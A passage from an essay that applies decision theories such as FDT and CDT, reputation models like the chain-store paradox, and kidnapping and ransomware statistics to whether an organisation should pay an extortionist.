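Abram Demski, who worked on decision theory at MIRI, replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that one should judge agents by how well they do given that process. In Bomb, an agent who would take the left-hand box finds a bomb there once in a trillion trillion times. Demski compared complaining about that one case to rejecting a good bet because it happened to lose.

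A gambler who has lost a bet can't undo it, but the agent in Bomb can still take the other box, so she is more like a losing gambler who could leave without paying. Most people would say that he should pay, but they may be thinking of honesty or his reputation, and MacAskill designed the case so that neither is relevant.

MacAskill also objected that judging choices by the odds that held beforehand seems to ignore what one has learned since. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then discovers that she prefers hummus should obviously order hummus. Demski agreed that she should, and pointed out that the policy "order whichever you turn out to like" does better than "always order avocado" even by her original expectations. An agent of the kind he defends therefore uses most of what she learns in the ordinary way. She departs from this only when what she observes depends on how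 she would respond to it, as it does in Bomb and may when an extortionist's letter arrives.

Another commenter noticed that MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left-hand box, the predictor learned only how the agent responds to an empty box. A real agent who sees a bomb should then take the right-hand box, even according to theories like FDT. They recommend taking the box with the bomb only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

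The same point applies to a more ordinary extortionist. Suppose he has studied how a board deals with invoices and lawsuits and concluded that it dislikes trouble and usually pays. He has not worked out what it would do about a threat to publish its emails. His forecast would be the same even if the board treated such threats differently from invoices, so FDT gives the board no reason to refuse on account of that forecast.

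### Whether a guess about a board counts as a prediction

MacAskill's other objections concern how a decision relates to a prediction of it. He says that in most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm. She may know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the case for taking one doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor makes her forecast. Demski suggested that defenders could accept this result. MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its original appeal.

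He also thinks that the theory's advice changes too abruptly. Suppose a physical process makes people inclined to take one box and also tends to put money in that box. Under FDT, the agent should take both boxes, because this is just a correlation. But the process could instead work through an onlooker who sees signs of the inclination and puts in the money. If the onlooker counts as a predictor, the agent should take one box. In a series of onlookers, each slightly more sophisticated than the last, a tiny difference would at some point reverse FDT's advice.

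Some defenders deny that the advice would change, arguing that noticing a sign of someone's inclination is different from working out her decision. Others reply that every theory based on expected value has such tipping points, since an option worth 1 beats one worth 0.999. That is true, but near an ordinary tipping point the two options are almost equally good, so a mistake matters little. In MacAskill's series, the advice could reverse when a great deal of money is at stake. The pragmatic version of FDT avoids this because it weights links by probability. As the onlookers become more sophisticated, the agent gradually becomes more confident of the link, and she changes her mind when both options have the same expected value.

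His most radical objection is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He describes two calculators that are identical except that the second, from a foreign country, puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when the first does not. If the sign has its usual meaning in that country, the calculators compute different things. If people there use it the other way round, the calculators compute the same thing in different notation. The machines' internal workings don't determine which is the case. And if any interpretation is allowed, part of the US economy might turn out to run the agent's algorithm, so she would have to imagine the economy changing whenever she imagined deciding differently.

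Defenders reply that the sign makes no practical difference, because anyone who knows one calculator's answer can easily work out the other's. Nobody has found a usable translation between the economy and a person's decisions. The reply seems adequate for extortion, where the output is whether the money arrives and there is little doubt about how to interpret it.

It is harder to say what else would have been different if the board had decided differently. Schwarz objects that FDT requires the agent to suppose something mathematically false, that a function gives an output it does not give. Anything can be derived from a mathematical falsehood, so it is unclear how the agent can draw one conclusion and not another. He asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that refuses, which involves no impossible mathematics. A board could easily do this, but being the kind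 of board that refuses might also be evidence that it had good backups or little money. FDT is not supposed to credit the decision with preventing threats that those would have prevented anyway.

The question of human guesswork came up in July 2026 in the comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an essay defending FDT. The essay uses the example of Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert and a driver will take her to town only if he thinks she will pay him once she gets there. A perceptive driver leaves a CDT agent to die because she would not pay on arrival, but rescues an FDT agent because she would. The essay concedes that a driver cannot inspect a stranger's source code, but argues that people constantly reveal what rules they follow, in some cases by publishing long blog posts about them.

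A commenter objected that an FDT agent would not pay a human driver, because the driver reads her face and, however well he does it, isn't running her algorithm. The commenter then doubted this objection, because the agent's expression reflects her beliefs about whether she will pay, and those beliefs may result from how she makes decisions.

The second thoughts seem right. Subjunctive dependence covers even a scribe who copies a calculator's display without doing any arithmetic. So an extortionist's guess can depend on a board's reasoning even if he doesn't reproduce it. The guess only has to be one that would have been different if the board's way of deciding had led to a different vote. If he has read the minutes of a meeting at which the same directors argued about an earlier threat and paid, his guess depends on their reasoning, provided they still reason the same way. It doesn't if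 he knows only that most organisations in their field pay. Other cases fall in between. He may guess from the chair's public statements when a director he has never heard of has the deciding vote. Her reasoning could change the result without changing his guess.

An extortionist's rough guess about whether a target will pay can create subjunctive dependence, but often only a little. Suppose he is right 80% of the time about both payers and refusers, and threatens only those he expects to pay. In the $50,000 case, a policy of refusing then costs 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000 on average, and a policy of paying costs 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000, so paying is the better policy under FDT. Refusing becomes better only if his accuracy exceeds about 91%.

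Even these figures hold only if his accuracy comes entirely from the board's way of deciding. His overall success rate at predicting who pays would be weak evidence that it does. If 80% of organisations in a field pay, an extortionist who assumes that everybody pays is right 80% of the time, yet refusing would not save anyone from a threat.

### The argument in 2026

The dispute revived on June 29, 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog posted an attack on FDT. He argued that the theory is too poorly defined to give advice and that the advice people attribute to it is wrong. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers the objection about bad advice and leaves the one about vagueness to specialists.

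In Newcomb's Revenge, one of the blogger's examples, a second predictor offers the usual two boxes but fills box B only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. CDT agents get $1,001,000 and FDT agents get $1,000. The essay replies that an FDT agent who knew about this predictor would allow for the possibility that she was in his simulation, and would change her answer. He can beat her only by deceiving the simulated version of her about which problem she faces. A deceptive predictor could equally well reward people for taking one box, and then the FDT agent would get $1,001,000 and the CDT agent $1,000. The essay argues that such cases cancel out, and that FDT does better in the fair problems that remain.

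The two predictors cancel out only if they are equally likely. That may be a reasonable assumption about imaginary predictors, but an organisation usually knows something about the people who might threaten it. An extortionist who wanted to make an example of organisations that boast of never paying would be a real version of the second predictor. Symmetry gives no reason to think there are as many people who would reward the boast.

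Schmied proposed a way to end the dispute in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 8, 2026). (LessWrong is an internet forum where many supporters of FDT write.) Both sides accept that the victim of a blackmailer who predicts almost perfectly should have committed to refusing beforehand if she could. Schmied therefore suggests making one general commitment now, before any threat arrives, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. He calls this "the great commitment".

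Someone who has made the commitment behaves like an FDT agent, he says, but she needn't claim that refusing is rational or that her choice affects the past. She refuses out of something like loyalty to her past self. Decision theory would then be about which choices are rational, and commitment theory about when people should make their future selves choose irrationally.

Schmied tests the idea on a version of Bomb in which the safe box contains a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. His committed agent reaches for the safe box, finds that she can't betray herself, and takes the lethal one. He writes that whether a real person could do this is an empirical question. Some readers replied that they might give up a few hundred dollars to honour a past commitment but would not burn to death for one. If a board's commitment to its policy has a similar limit, an extortionist who knows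 the limit can get paid by threatening something worse.

Schmied does not think the proposal ultimately works, because he believes that "no one can actually avoid metaphysics". In the essay series that includes the proposal, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he starts with commitment theory and then defends the metaphysical claims he thinks FDT needs.

### Choosing a policy and casting a vote

MacAskill had already suggested something similar in 2019. He would use CDT to assess acts, characters, rules and anything else that has consequences. Paying a blackmailer can then be the right act even though the right kind of person would refuse. He compares this to utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most wellbeing. Utilitarians may do more good if they keep promises and tell the truth without calculating the benefits each time. Demski objected that a CDT agent who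 could choose a decision procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over CDT. He thinks people who follow a good theory should choose to keep following it.

Much of the disagreement goes away if "Which policy should we adopt?" and "What should we do now?" are separate questions. The table shows what remains, assuming that the extortionist predicts well enough for refusal to be the better policy, the payment would stay secret, and the directors care only about the costs.

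| The board's position | CDT | Commitment theory | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat has arrived, and the board can bind itself | Bind itself to refuse | Bind itself to refuse | Refuse any threat that comes |
| A threat has arrived, and a binding penalty makes paying cost more than refusing | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A threat has arrived, and the board has committed itself to refusing but can still reverse its policy | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
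| A threat has arrived, and the board never made any commitment | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

The theories differ only after a threat has arrived, and only if nothing external commits the directors to refusing. A board that wants to avoid the dispute can therefore set up a real penalty for paying in advance of any threat, such as a promise to refund donors if it pays.

A board without such a penalty can't get the benefit of a refusal policy if its directors agree that paying will be sensible once a threat arrives, because they would still pay. To benefit, they have to become people who would in fact refuse, and whether refusing would then be rational is a further question.

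Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan even when it conflicts with what she now prefers. Some of these depend on whether it can be rational not to reconsider. A board could at least apply this idea in practice by deciding in advance to reopen its policy only if it learns something new about how extortionists behave, and not because it has received a threat. Schwarz would presumably say that if the directors did reopen the policy, they ought to pay.

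The timing of the extortionist's research matters too. A commitment made in April can't affect a forecast based on emails stolen in March, so a CDT agent would not make it to influence that forecast, whereas FDT may still recommend refusing. Schmied thinks the difference hardly matters for people, since nobody has predicted them accurately enough to distinguish someone who made the commitment from someone who followed FDT all along. He is probably right about that, but if extortionists predict so crudely, FDT will often recommend that an uncommitted board pay too.

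## When paying one extortionist attracts others

An extortionist who can't predict how a target will respond can still find out how it responded last time. If he hears that an organisation has paid, he has a reason to threaten it too. Even a board that follows CDT should count this reputation effect against paying. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may therefore cost much more than $10,000, and suggests that this is why many people feel so strongly that one should refuse.

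The size of the effect depends on people who are still deciding whether to threaten anyone.

### When a threat is worth making

Let *w* be the chance that the target pays, *M* the sum demanded, and *K* what the threat costs the extortionist, including his time, the expense of getting hold of the files and the risk of prison. If he cares only about money, he makes the threat when

*w* × *M* > *K*,

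or equivalently when *w* > *K* / *M*.

Suppose an extortionist has to spend $10,000 to make a demand for $50,000. He goes ahead if he thinks the chance of payment is above 20%. News that the target has refused somebody else deters him only if it lowers his estimate from above 20% to below it. A fall from 90% to 40% would not stop him, but it would stop someone who had to spend $30,000 bribing an employee for the documents and so needed a 60% chance. A person who emails the same demand to thousands of addresses at five cents each needs only a one-in-a-million chance of payment. No reputation will bring his estimate down that far, so a record of refusing protects mainly against threats that are expensive to make.

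A target can also try to raise *K*. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Bob then acquires a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in response, carrying out her threat would cost her $2,500 instead of $500, and would cost him $11,000 instead of $10,000. An organisation might do something similar by promising to pursue any extortionist through the courts, however expensive and embarrassing that is.

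An extortionist who knows nothing about a particular target will probably go by what similar organisations do. A payment then raises *w* for the whole field, and most of the harm falls on other organisations. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares resistance to a public good, which benefits everyone but which each would prefer someone else to provide. A board that counts only its own losses will therefore refuse less often than would be best for the field. A charity that cares about the whole field has more reason to refuse than its own losses alone would give it.

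### Nine later payments

In the case of the stolen correspondence, where refusing costs $500,000 on average, refusal breaks even if it prevents nine later payments of $50,000. With *c* again the chance that the extortionist carries out the threat and *D* the damage if he does, the break-even number is

(*c* × *D* − *M*) / *M*.

This calculation ignores interest and assumes that nobody threatens an organisation that has refused to pay. The table gives the number of payments, rounded up, in different circumstances.

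| Change to the example | Later payments that refusal must prevent |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| The demands would come once a year, and money earns 5% interest | 13 |
| There is only a 30% chance that later extortionists learn what the organisation did | 30 |
| Disclosure would cost $10,000,000 | 99 |
| This demand and all later ones are for $200,000 | 2 |

Nine is already a large number for a small research organisation, which presumably doesn't expect a serious demand every year. An organisation that will close when its grant runs out, or that plans to publish the correspondence next spring anyway, can hardly expect to prevent nine payments. The reputation argument is also weak when the threatened harm is very large compared with the demand, and much stronger when the demand is nearly as large as the harm.

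Keeping a payment secret makes it less likely to attract other extortionists, but the one who was paid may still come back or tell his friends. If the organisation refuses and he publishes the files, everybody can see that it did not buy his silence. If he gives up instead, nobody learns of the refusal unless the organisation announces it, which would reveal that it has something worth stealing.

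The assumption that refusers receive no more threats is optimistic. If one later extortionist would threaten the organisation whatever it had done before, refusing him as well would cost another $500,000. Refusing both would then be cheaper only if paying the first would have brought more than nineteen later demands. Each further threat that would arrive anyway raises that threshold by ten. Counting the first demand, refusing is cheaper only if a refuser receives fewer than a tenth as many threats as a payer, the same proportion as under FDT's rule for this case.

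### The chain-store paradox

The argument so far depends on later extortionists treating a refusal as a sign of what the target will do next. The economist Reinhard Selten noticed that perfectly rational ones might not. In his example, from *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), a chain of shops has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If he stays out, he earns 1 and the chain earns 5 in that town. If he opens, the chain can share the market, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing.

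The chain earns 40 if it shares the market with all twenty competitors. It would earn 85 if it fought the first three and frightened off the other seventeen, so fighting early looks sensible.

But in the last town the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it will share the market. The last competitor knows this and opens his shop. In the nineteenth town, the chain would fight only to influence the last competitor, who will open whatever happens, so it shares that market as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every competitor opens a shop and the chain never fights.

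An organisation that expects a known number of demands is in the same position, provided everyone knows that paying is better for it than refusing in any single encounter. It will pay the last extortionist whatever it did before, so refusing the second-to-last won't deter him, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier demand, back to the first. Even a CDT agent who had refused nineteen times in a row would pay the twentieth extortionist, and he would expect her to pay.

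Selten accepted the logic but did not think people would behave this way. Martin's *Behavioral Antitrust* describes Selten's alternative, in which the chain fights until only a few towns remain. Selten thought people decide by routine, by imagining what may happen, or by abstract reasoning, and don't always trust the reasoning. They can picture the last two to four encounters clearly enough to see that fighting is pointless there, but they can't picture twenty that clearly, so early competitors take the threat of a price war seriously.

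Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, show that the difficulty only partly disappears when no encounter is known to be the last. With an endless series of challengers, one stable outcome is that the chain would fight anyone who entered, so everyone stays out, provided the chain cares enough about the future. Another is that every challenger enters and the chain never fights, and there are infinitely many stable outcomes in between. An organisation with no planned closing date may therefore be able to deter extortionists by refusing to pay, but the theory does not guarantee that it will.

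In the $50,000 case, an organisation cares enough about the future only if a dollar lost at the next demand matters to it at least 90% as much as a dollar lost now. At 90%, an endless series of later payments is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 payments today, which is the break-even number. If money earns 5% a year, demands must come at least about every two years to meet this threshold. An organisation that expects them less often can't justify refusing on grounds of its own reputation, however long it lasts.

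### A small doubt about the target

Selten's argument depends on everyone being certain that the target would rather pay. Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) drops this assumption. In their model, a monopolist is probably "weak", meaning it loses by fighting in any single encounter, but there is a small chance *p* that it is "strong" and prefers to fight. Only the monopolist knows which it is. Competitors revise *p* based on what they see it do.

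A strong target of extortion would be one that always refuses, perhaps because its directors are too proud to pay or think paying criminals is wrong. A weak target would prefer to pay, but it may refuse so as to be mistaken for a strong one. If it ever pays, everybody knows it is weak. Selten's argument then applies, and every later extortionist threatens it and gets paid.

The mathematics follows from the extortionist's condition for making a threat. He goes ahead only if he puts the chance of refusal at no more than

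*b* = 1 − *K* / *M*.

Suppose he tries and the target refuses. A strong target was certain to refuse, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the next extortionist's estimate that the target is strong becomes

new *p* = *p* / P(refusal) ≥ *p* / *b*.

If making a threat costs half the sum demanded, *b* is one half, and each failed threat at least doubles the probability that extortionists assign to the target being strong. A probability of one in a thousand passes 50% after at most nine failed threats, and after that no extortionist thinks a threat worthwhile. The table shows the largest number of extortionists who would threaten a target that never pays.

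| Cost of a threat as a share of the demand | If *p* starts at 1 in 10 | If *p* starts at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 |
| 20% | 10 | 30 |
| 1% | 229 | 687 |

The strength of the initial suspicion matters far less than the cost of making a threat. Milgrom and Roberts calculate that in a case like the first row, even a suspicion of one in a billion limits the number of challengers to 14. But when threats cost 1% of the demand, the limit is so high that an organisation could go bankrupt establishing its reputation.

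Usually, though, even a weak target has few demands to refuse. When enough encounters remain, it would refuse in order to protect its reputation, and extortionists who realise this don't threaten it. In Kreps and Wilson's model, if making a threat costs half the amount demanded and *p* is one in a thousand, no extortionist makes a threat while more than ten encounters remain.

Deterrence fails only when few potential extortionists are left. Suppose that *p*, the probability that the target always refuses, is one in ten, a threat costs half the demand, and refusing costs less than twice as much as paying. Nobody threatens the target until three potential extortionists are left, and then the first of them does. A weak target refuses him with probability one third, so the overall chance of refusal is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 40%. He therefore has a 60% chance of being paid and needs only 50% to break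 even. If the target pays, the other two threaten it and get paid as well. If it refuses, *p* rises to 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%, which makes the next extortionist indifferent between threatening and not threatening.

In the $50,000 case, refusing costs ten times as much as paying, which makes the last stages more complicated. Kreps and Wilson find that the general pattern still holds if the series of demands is long enough. They also find that a target that cares too little about the future pays the first demand, and their formula gives the same 90% threshold for these figures.

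According to Martin, Selten complained in 1990 that Kreps and Wilson had avoided the problem by studying a different game, since his own paradox remains when nobody has any doubts. That is a fair point about the original puzzle, but the version with doubts is more useful for an actual board, because outsiders are never certain how it will vote.

Milgrom and Roberts give several reasons why outsiders might be unsure how a firm will act. The firm may have bound itself in advance, or the encounter may be part of a larger game. The people in the firm also have different preferences and information, so its decisions need not follow from a single set of aims. An organisation whose staff have published arguments for refusing extortionists probably starts with a higher *p* than most, and has more to lose if outsiders learn that it paid.

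A target's concern for its reputation can deter a challenger who knows that the target is weak. Milgrom and Roberts describe a firm that faces two possible challengers in turn. The firm and the first challenger both know that the firm is weak, and each knows that the other knows, but the firm isn't sure what the second challenger knows. Fighting the first challenger costs the firm 0.2 and has an even chance of keeping the second one out, which is worth 1, so the firm gains 0.3 on average by fighting. The first challenger can work this out and stays away. Similarly, an extortionist who has read a board's emails and knows that the board would like to pay may still expect a refusal if other people haven't read them.

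Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that their results depend heavily on their assumptions. In their model, a single concession destroys a reputation, which makes the reputation more valuable. A real organisation can replace its directors and start again, so one payment may do less lasting harm. Kreps and Wilson also suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt to build into a model. Their model shows that a target's record could deter rational extortionists, but it can't show that this happens in practice.

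### Leaks and stubborn extortionists

In these models, outsiders learn about the target only by watching how it responds to challenges. In real organisations, former employees also talk, and accounts may show an unexplained payment to a law firm. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) adds a signal at the end of each period that gives everyone some evidence about whether the monopolist is strong. A longer series of encounters then makes a reputation for toughness more valuable, but also harder for a weak monopolist to keep, because the signals gradually reveal its weakness.

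Dilmé and Kolb find that deterrence can survive this if fighting costs little enough. Above a certain cost, which depends on how informative the signals are, a weak monopolist with a poor initial reputation faces an immediate challenge, however many encounters lie ahead. For a target of extortion, the cost of fighting is the extra loss from refusing, which in the $50,000 case is nine times the saving from avoiding one later demand. Leaks could therefore easily ruin a policy of pretending to be tough, though they would not harm an organisation whose directors really would refuse.

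An extortionist may have a reputation to protect too. If he doesn't carry out his threat after a refusal, his next victim will be less afraid of him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that members of the mafia may gain respect by carrying out threats, but suggests that a reputation for making threats usually harms the person who makes them.

In Kreps and Wilson's analysis, a monopolist and an opponent who meet repeatedly, each unsure how tough the other is, play a game of chicken. At each stage, both are likely to hold out in the hope that the other is about to give way, and both lose money while this continues. The side with the weaker reputation, after allowing for what each has at stake, may give way at the start. The conflict is much milder if only one of them will be involved in later encounters, because the other has little reason to pretend to be tough.

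A target should therefore expect a gang that lives by extortion to be less likely to back down than a former employee with a grudge and one set of files. The gang may publish the target's files, even at a loss, to frighten its other victims. This raises both *c* and the loss from refusing in the earlier formulas. But a gang with a reputation also has some reason to keep its promises to victims who pay.

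### Experiments with challengers and defenders

Jung, Kagel and Levin tested the chain-store game in a laboratory in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (1994). Three monopolists and four entrants took part in each round, and each monopolist met a series of different entrants over eight periods. The payoff tables had neutral labels, so players had no particular reason to think about shops or price wars. A weak monopolist earned more in any single period by giving way, while a strong one earned more by fighting. Some sessions included strong monopolists, as in Kreps and Wilson's model, and others had only weak ones, as in Selten's.

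Weak monopolists often fought every entrant in the early periods, whether or not the experimenters had included strong monopolists. Martin reports that subjects who already had experience of the game did so in 100% of cases in the Kreps and Wilson version and 85% in Selten's version, where the backward argument predicts that nobody will ever fight.

Selten would explain the more interesting figure, the 85%, by saying that the players couldn't picture eight encounters clearly enough to reason backwards from the last. Or they may have been able to, but suspected one another of enjoying a fight, which introduced the doubt that the experimenters had left out. Either explanation supports the idea that people resist early challenges to discourage later ones. However, Jung and colleagues rejected several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's exact theory.

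These percentages show how often the defenders fought. A board deciding whether to refuse would also want to know how many challengers stayed away because the defenders fought, since refusing can prevent the nine payments only by deterring challengers.

Experiments with more realistic markets have had mixed results. In 1985, the economists Mark Isaac and Vernon Smith set up a market in which a large firm with lower costs and more capital could have driven out a small one by cutting prices. None of the large firms did so, even when the experimenters changed the conditions to encourage it. The small firm did leave when the experimenters planted an accomplice with instructions to keep prices low. But the large firm had only one rival and no others to deter, so its restraint is weak evidence against the reputation argument.

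Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) also mention a classroom experiment with several markets, in which established firms only sometimes kept a monopoly. They conclude that economists still lack an experimental design that reliably produces predatory pricing. Martin cites a survey that concludes the opposite, that experimenters can reliably produce it in both simple games and rich markets. He adds that the details of the set-up affect the results of all such experiments.

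Bruttel and Glöckner criticise Jung and colleagues for simplifying the players' choices so much that we can learn little about real markets from the results. A real firm can set any price, whereas the monopolist in the experiment could only fight or give way. This simplification matters less for extortion, because a target's main choice is whether to pay. But the target can also haggle, stall or call the police, options that had no equivalent in the experiment.

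The bigger difference is that every entrant in the laboratory learns what the monopolist did before, and everyone knows how many periods there will be. An extortionist may not know how a target responded to earlier demands, or even whether it received any. Experiments like these can show that people use a record of resistance when they have one, but not how often real extortionists have one or how many potential extortionists would see it.

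Small stakes are another problem, though it is hard to say which way they distort the results. A student who fights an entrant gives up a little money and may enjoy fighting. Directors who refuse to pay an extortionist may lose their jobs and expose their colleagues' private messages, so many of them would be less willing to fight. But directors, unlike students, have to explain a payment to donors and auditors, which could make them more willing to refuse.

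The experienced players in the chain-store experiment could also learn from earlier games, whereas most boards will be facing their first demand. Martin cites research suggesting that managers are most likely to make mistakes when a decision is rare, gives no clear feedback and is outside their speciality. Extortion meets all three conditions. Feedback is especially poor for a board that refuses, because it sees the damage from the threat it received but not the threats its refusal prevented.

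## Kidnapping and ransomware: what followed payment and refusal

Researchers who compare many targets over many years may be able to detect the threats that refusals prevented. Kidnapping has the longest record, because some governments pay ransoms for their citizens and others announce they never will. There are many more ransomware cases, but most of the figures come from companies that sell services to victims.

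### Ransoms and later kidnappings

In March 1973 the terrorist group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded the release of several prisoners, including the man who had killed Robert Kennedy. President Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail, and within hours the kidnappers murdered both diplomats. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) recounts how Nixon's answer to one question became general policy. Brian Jenkins began studying hostage-taking in 1972 at RAND, an American research organisation, and has also worked on private cases that ended in a ransom.

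American officials defend the policy mainly as a deterrent. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) tested this idea with a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. The model treats kidnappings as random events with an average monthly rate. It estimates the dates, called changepoints, when that rate or whatever drives it shifts, along with the uncertainty about those dates. This made it possible to check whether kidnappings rose after kidnappers had won concessions, with less risk of confusing such a rise with a general change in terrorism.

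The study compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union, and with ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. Concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013. The United States and Britain avoided the 87% increase by mostly refusing to make concessions.

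The groups differ less in their behaviour than their reputations suggest. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers obtained a concession:

| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even when hostages came from countries thought to pay, fewer than one case in four brought a concession. Some of the concessions for Americans probably came from other governments, and some from the US government, which secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to free hostages in Lebanon. The study therefore compares countries that give in fairly often with those that give in less often.

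If conceding increases kidnappings by 87%, a refuser suffers 1 / 1.87 = 53% as many as it would if it conceded. Under FDT's rule, refusing is then better only if the loss from a payment is more than 53% of the loss from a refusal. For the organisation with the stolen correspondence, it is 10%. The comparison is loose, since a research organisation is not a country and its extortionists are not terrorists, but a deterrent effect that would matter greatly to a government could still be far too small to justify refusing that demand.

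New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reaches a different conclusion. The Washington policy institute used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken, and attributed most kidnappings to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point, whose 2015 study Jenkins summarises, likewise found that nationality has little influence on who gets kidnapped.

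These totals are inconclusive because they do not account for how many people of each nationality the kidnappers could reach. There may be more Americans than Italians in dangerous places, in which case the American total would have been even higher without the policy. Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following each group of countries over time. But their approach has another problem, because a gang that is growing stronger will probably both win more ransoms and take more hostages, even if the ransoms do not encourage further kidnapping.

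The findings may also be compatible. A ransom can lead to more kidnappings by funding them as well as by showing that a country gives in. Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, according to Jenkins, while Argentine guerrillas could raise more than that from one kidnapping. If a gang spends its ransom on guns and then seizes whichever foreigners it can, payment causes more kidnappings but refusal doesn't protect the refuser's own citizens. Governments would then have a good reason to refuse together, but a target that cares only about itself would have only a weak reason to refuse.

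Refusing to pay appears to be bad for the hostages, whatever it does for deterrence. New America found that among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union (excluding Britain) were freed, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. ISIS released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, but murdered three of its four American captives, and the fourth died in captivity. Part of the difference must come from jihadists' particular hatred of the United States. Still, a target that refuses should expect some extortionists to carry out their threats even when they gain nothing by it.

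### Kidnappers who found someone else to threaten

Individual countries' histories show more of what kidnappers did after a refusal. In September 1969 Brazilian guerrillas seized the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to get him back. It released 40 in June 1970 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas abducted that December. Paying seems to have encouraged more kidnappings and higher demands. But when Uruguay refused to release any prisoners, the Tupamaros killed an American adviser and went on kidnapping. Many of their kidnappings were for publicity, which a government can't withhold by refusing to pay.

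In Argentina, the government took a hard line and the guerrillas turned to companies, which paid. Demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The kidnappers evidently took account of who would pay, much as the reputation models predict. Government officials became less attractive targets, but the executives who replaced them were worse off. A board that judged its policy only by the number of threats it received would count this as a success and overlook the harm to the new targets.

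Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions does. Families in the United States have routinely paid ransoms, often with the FBI's help, yet kidnappings for ransom are uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. The high risk of capture deters extortionists even though they are likely to be paid.

He also says that a policy of refusing might fail to deter kidnappers who don't know about it, don't believe it or don't care. American policy has been unclear to outsiders because the government refused to pay terrorists but allowed families and companies to do so, exchanged prisoners with the Taliban, and tolerated concessions by its allies. Terrorists kidnapped 78 Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and at least 118 in the 1990s, so there was no obvious fall after 1973. But with an average of only eight cases a year, even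 a substantial effect could be hard to detect.

### How many ransomware victims pay

Ransomware gangs usually want only money, so they resemble the extortionist in the invented case more than terrorists do. Many now steal data, with or without encrypting it, and demand payment not to publish it.

The most widely quoted totals come from Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools and adds up payments to wallets it has linked to gangs. When The Record published *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, Chainalysis had traced about $820 million for 2025 and expected the figure to reach $900 million as it identified more payments. Its total for 2024 grew in the same way, from $813 million to $892 million. The reported fall of 8% therefore compares an early count for 2025 with a later count for 2024, and may turn out to be a slight rise.

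The proportion of victims who pay has changed much more. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives Chainalysis's figures as 78.9% in 2022, 62.8% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion and belongs to the backup software company Veeam, sees a similar trend among its clients. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* reports that 23% of them paid in the third quarter of 2025, and that the rate was 19% among those whose data had only been stolen. By the second quarter of 2026, the overall rate had reached a new low and the rate for data theft alone had dropped to 15%, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

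The two companies plainly cover different sets of victims. Chainalysis's median payment for 2025 was $59,556, while Coveware's was $140,000 in the third quarter of that year. A business that hires a response firm is probably larger than one that pays without help. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the subject, and Veeam in particular benefits if people conclude that backups are a better investment than ransoms. The figures do not come from a random sample of victims, though these commercial interests are no reason to think them false.

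The number of attacks that ransomware gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025, while the payment rate fell. If refusal deterred extortionists in general, one might have expected attacks to fall too. Dividing Chainalysis's totals by the number of claimed attacks suggests that the average attack brought in 33% to 39% less than the year before, depending on the final 2025 total.

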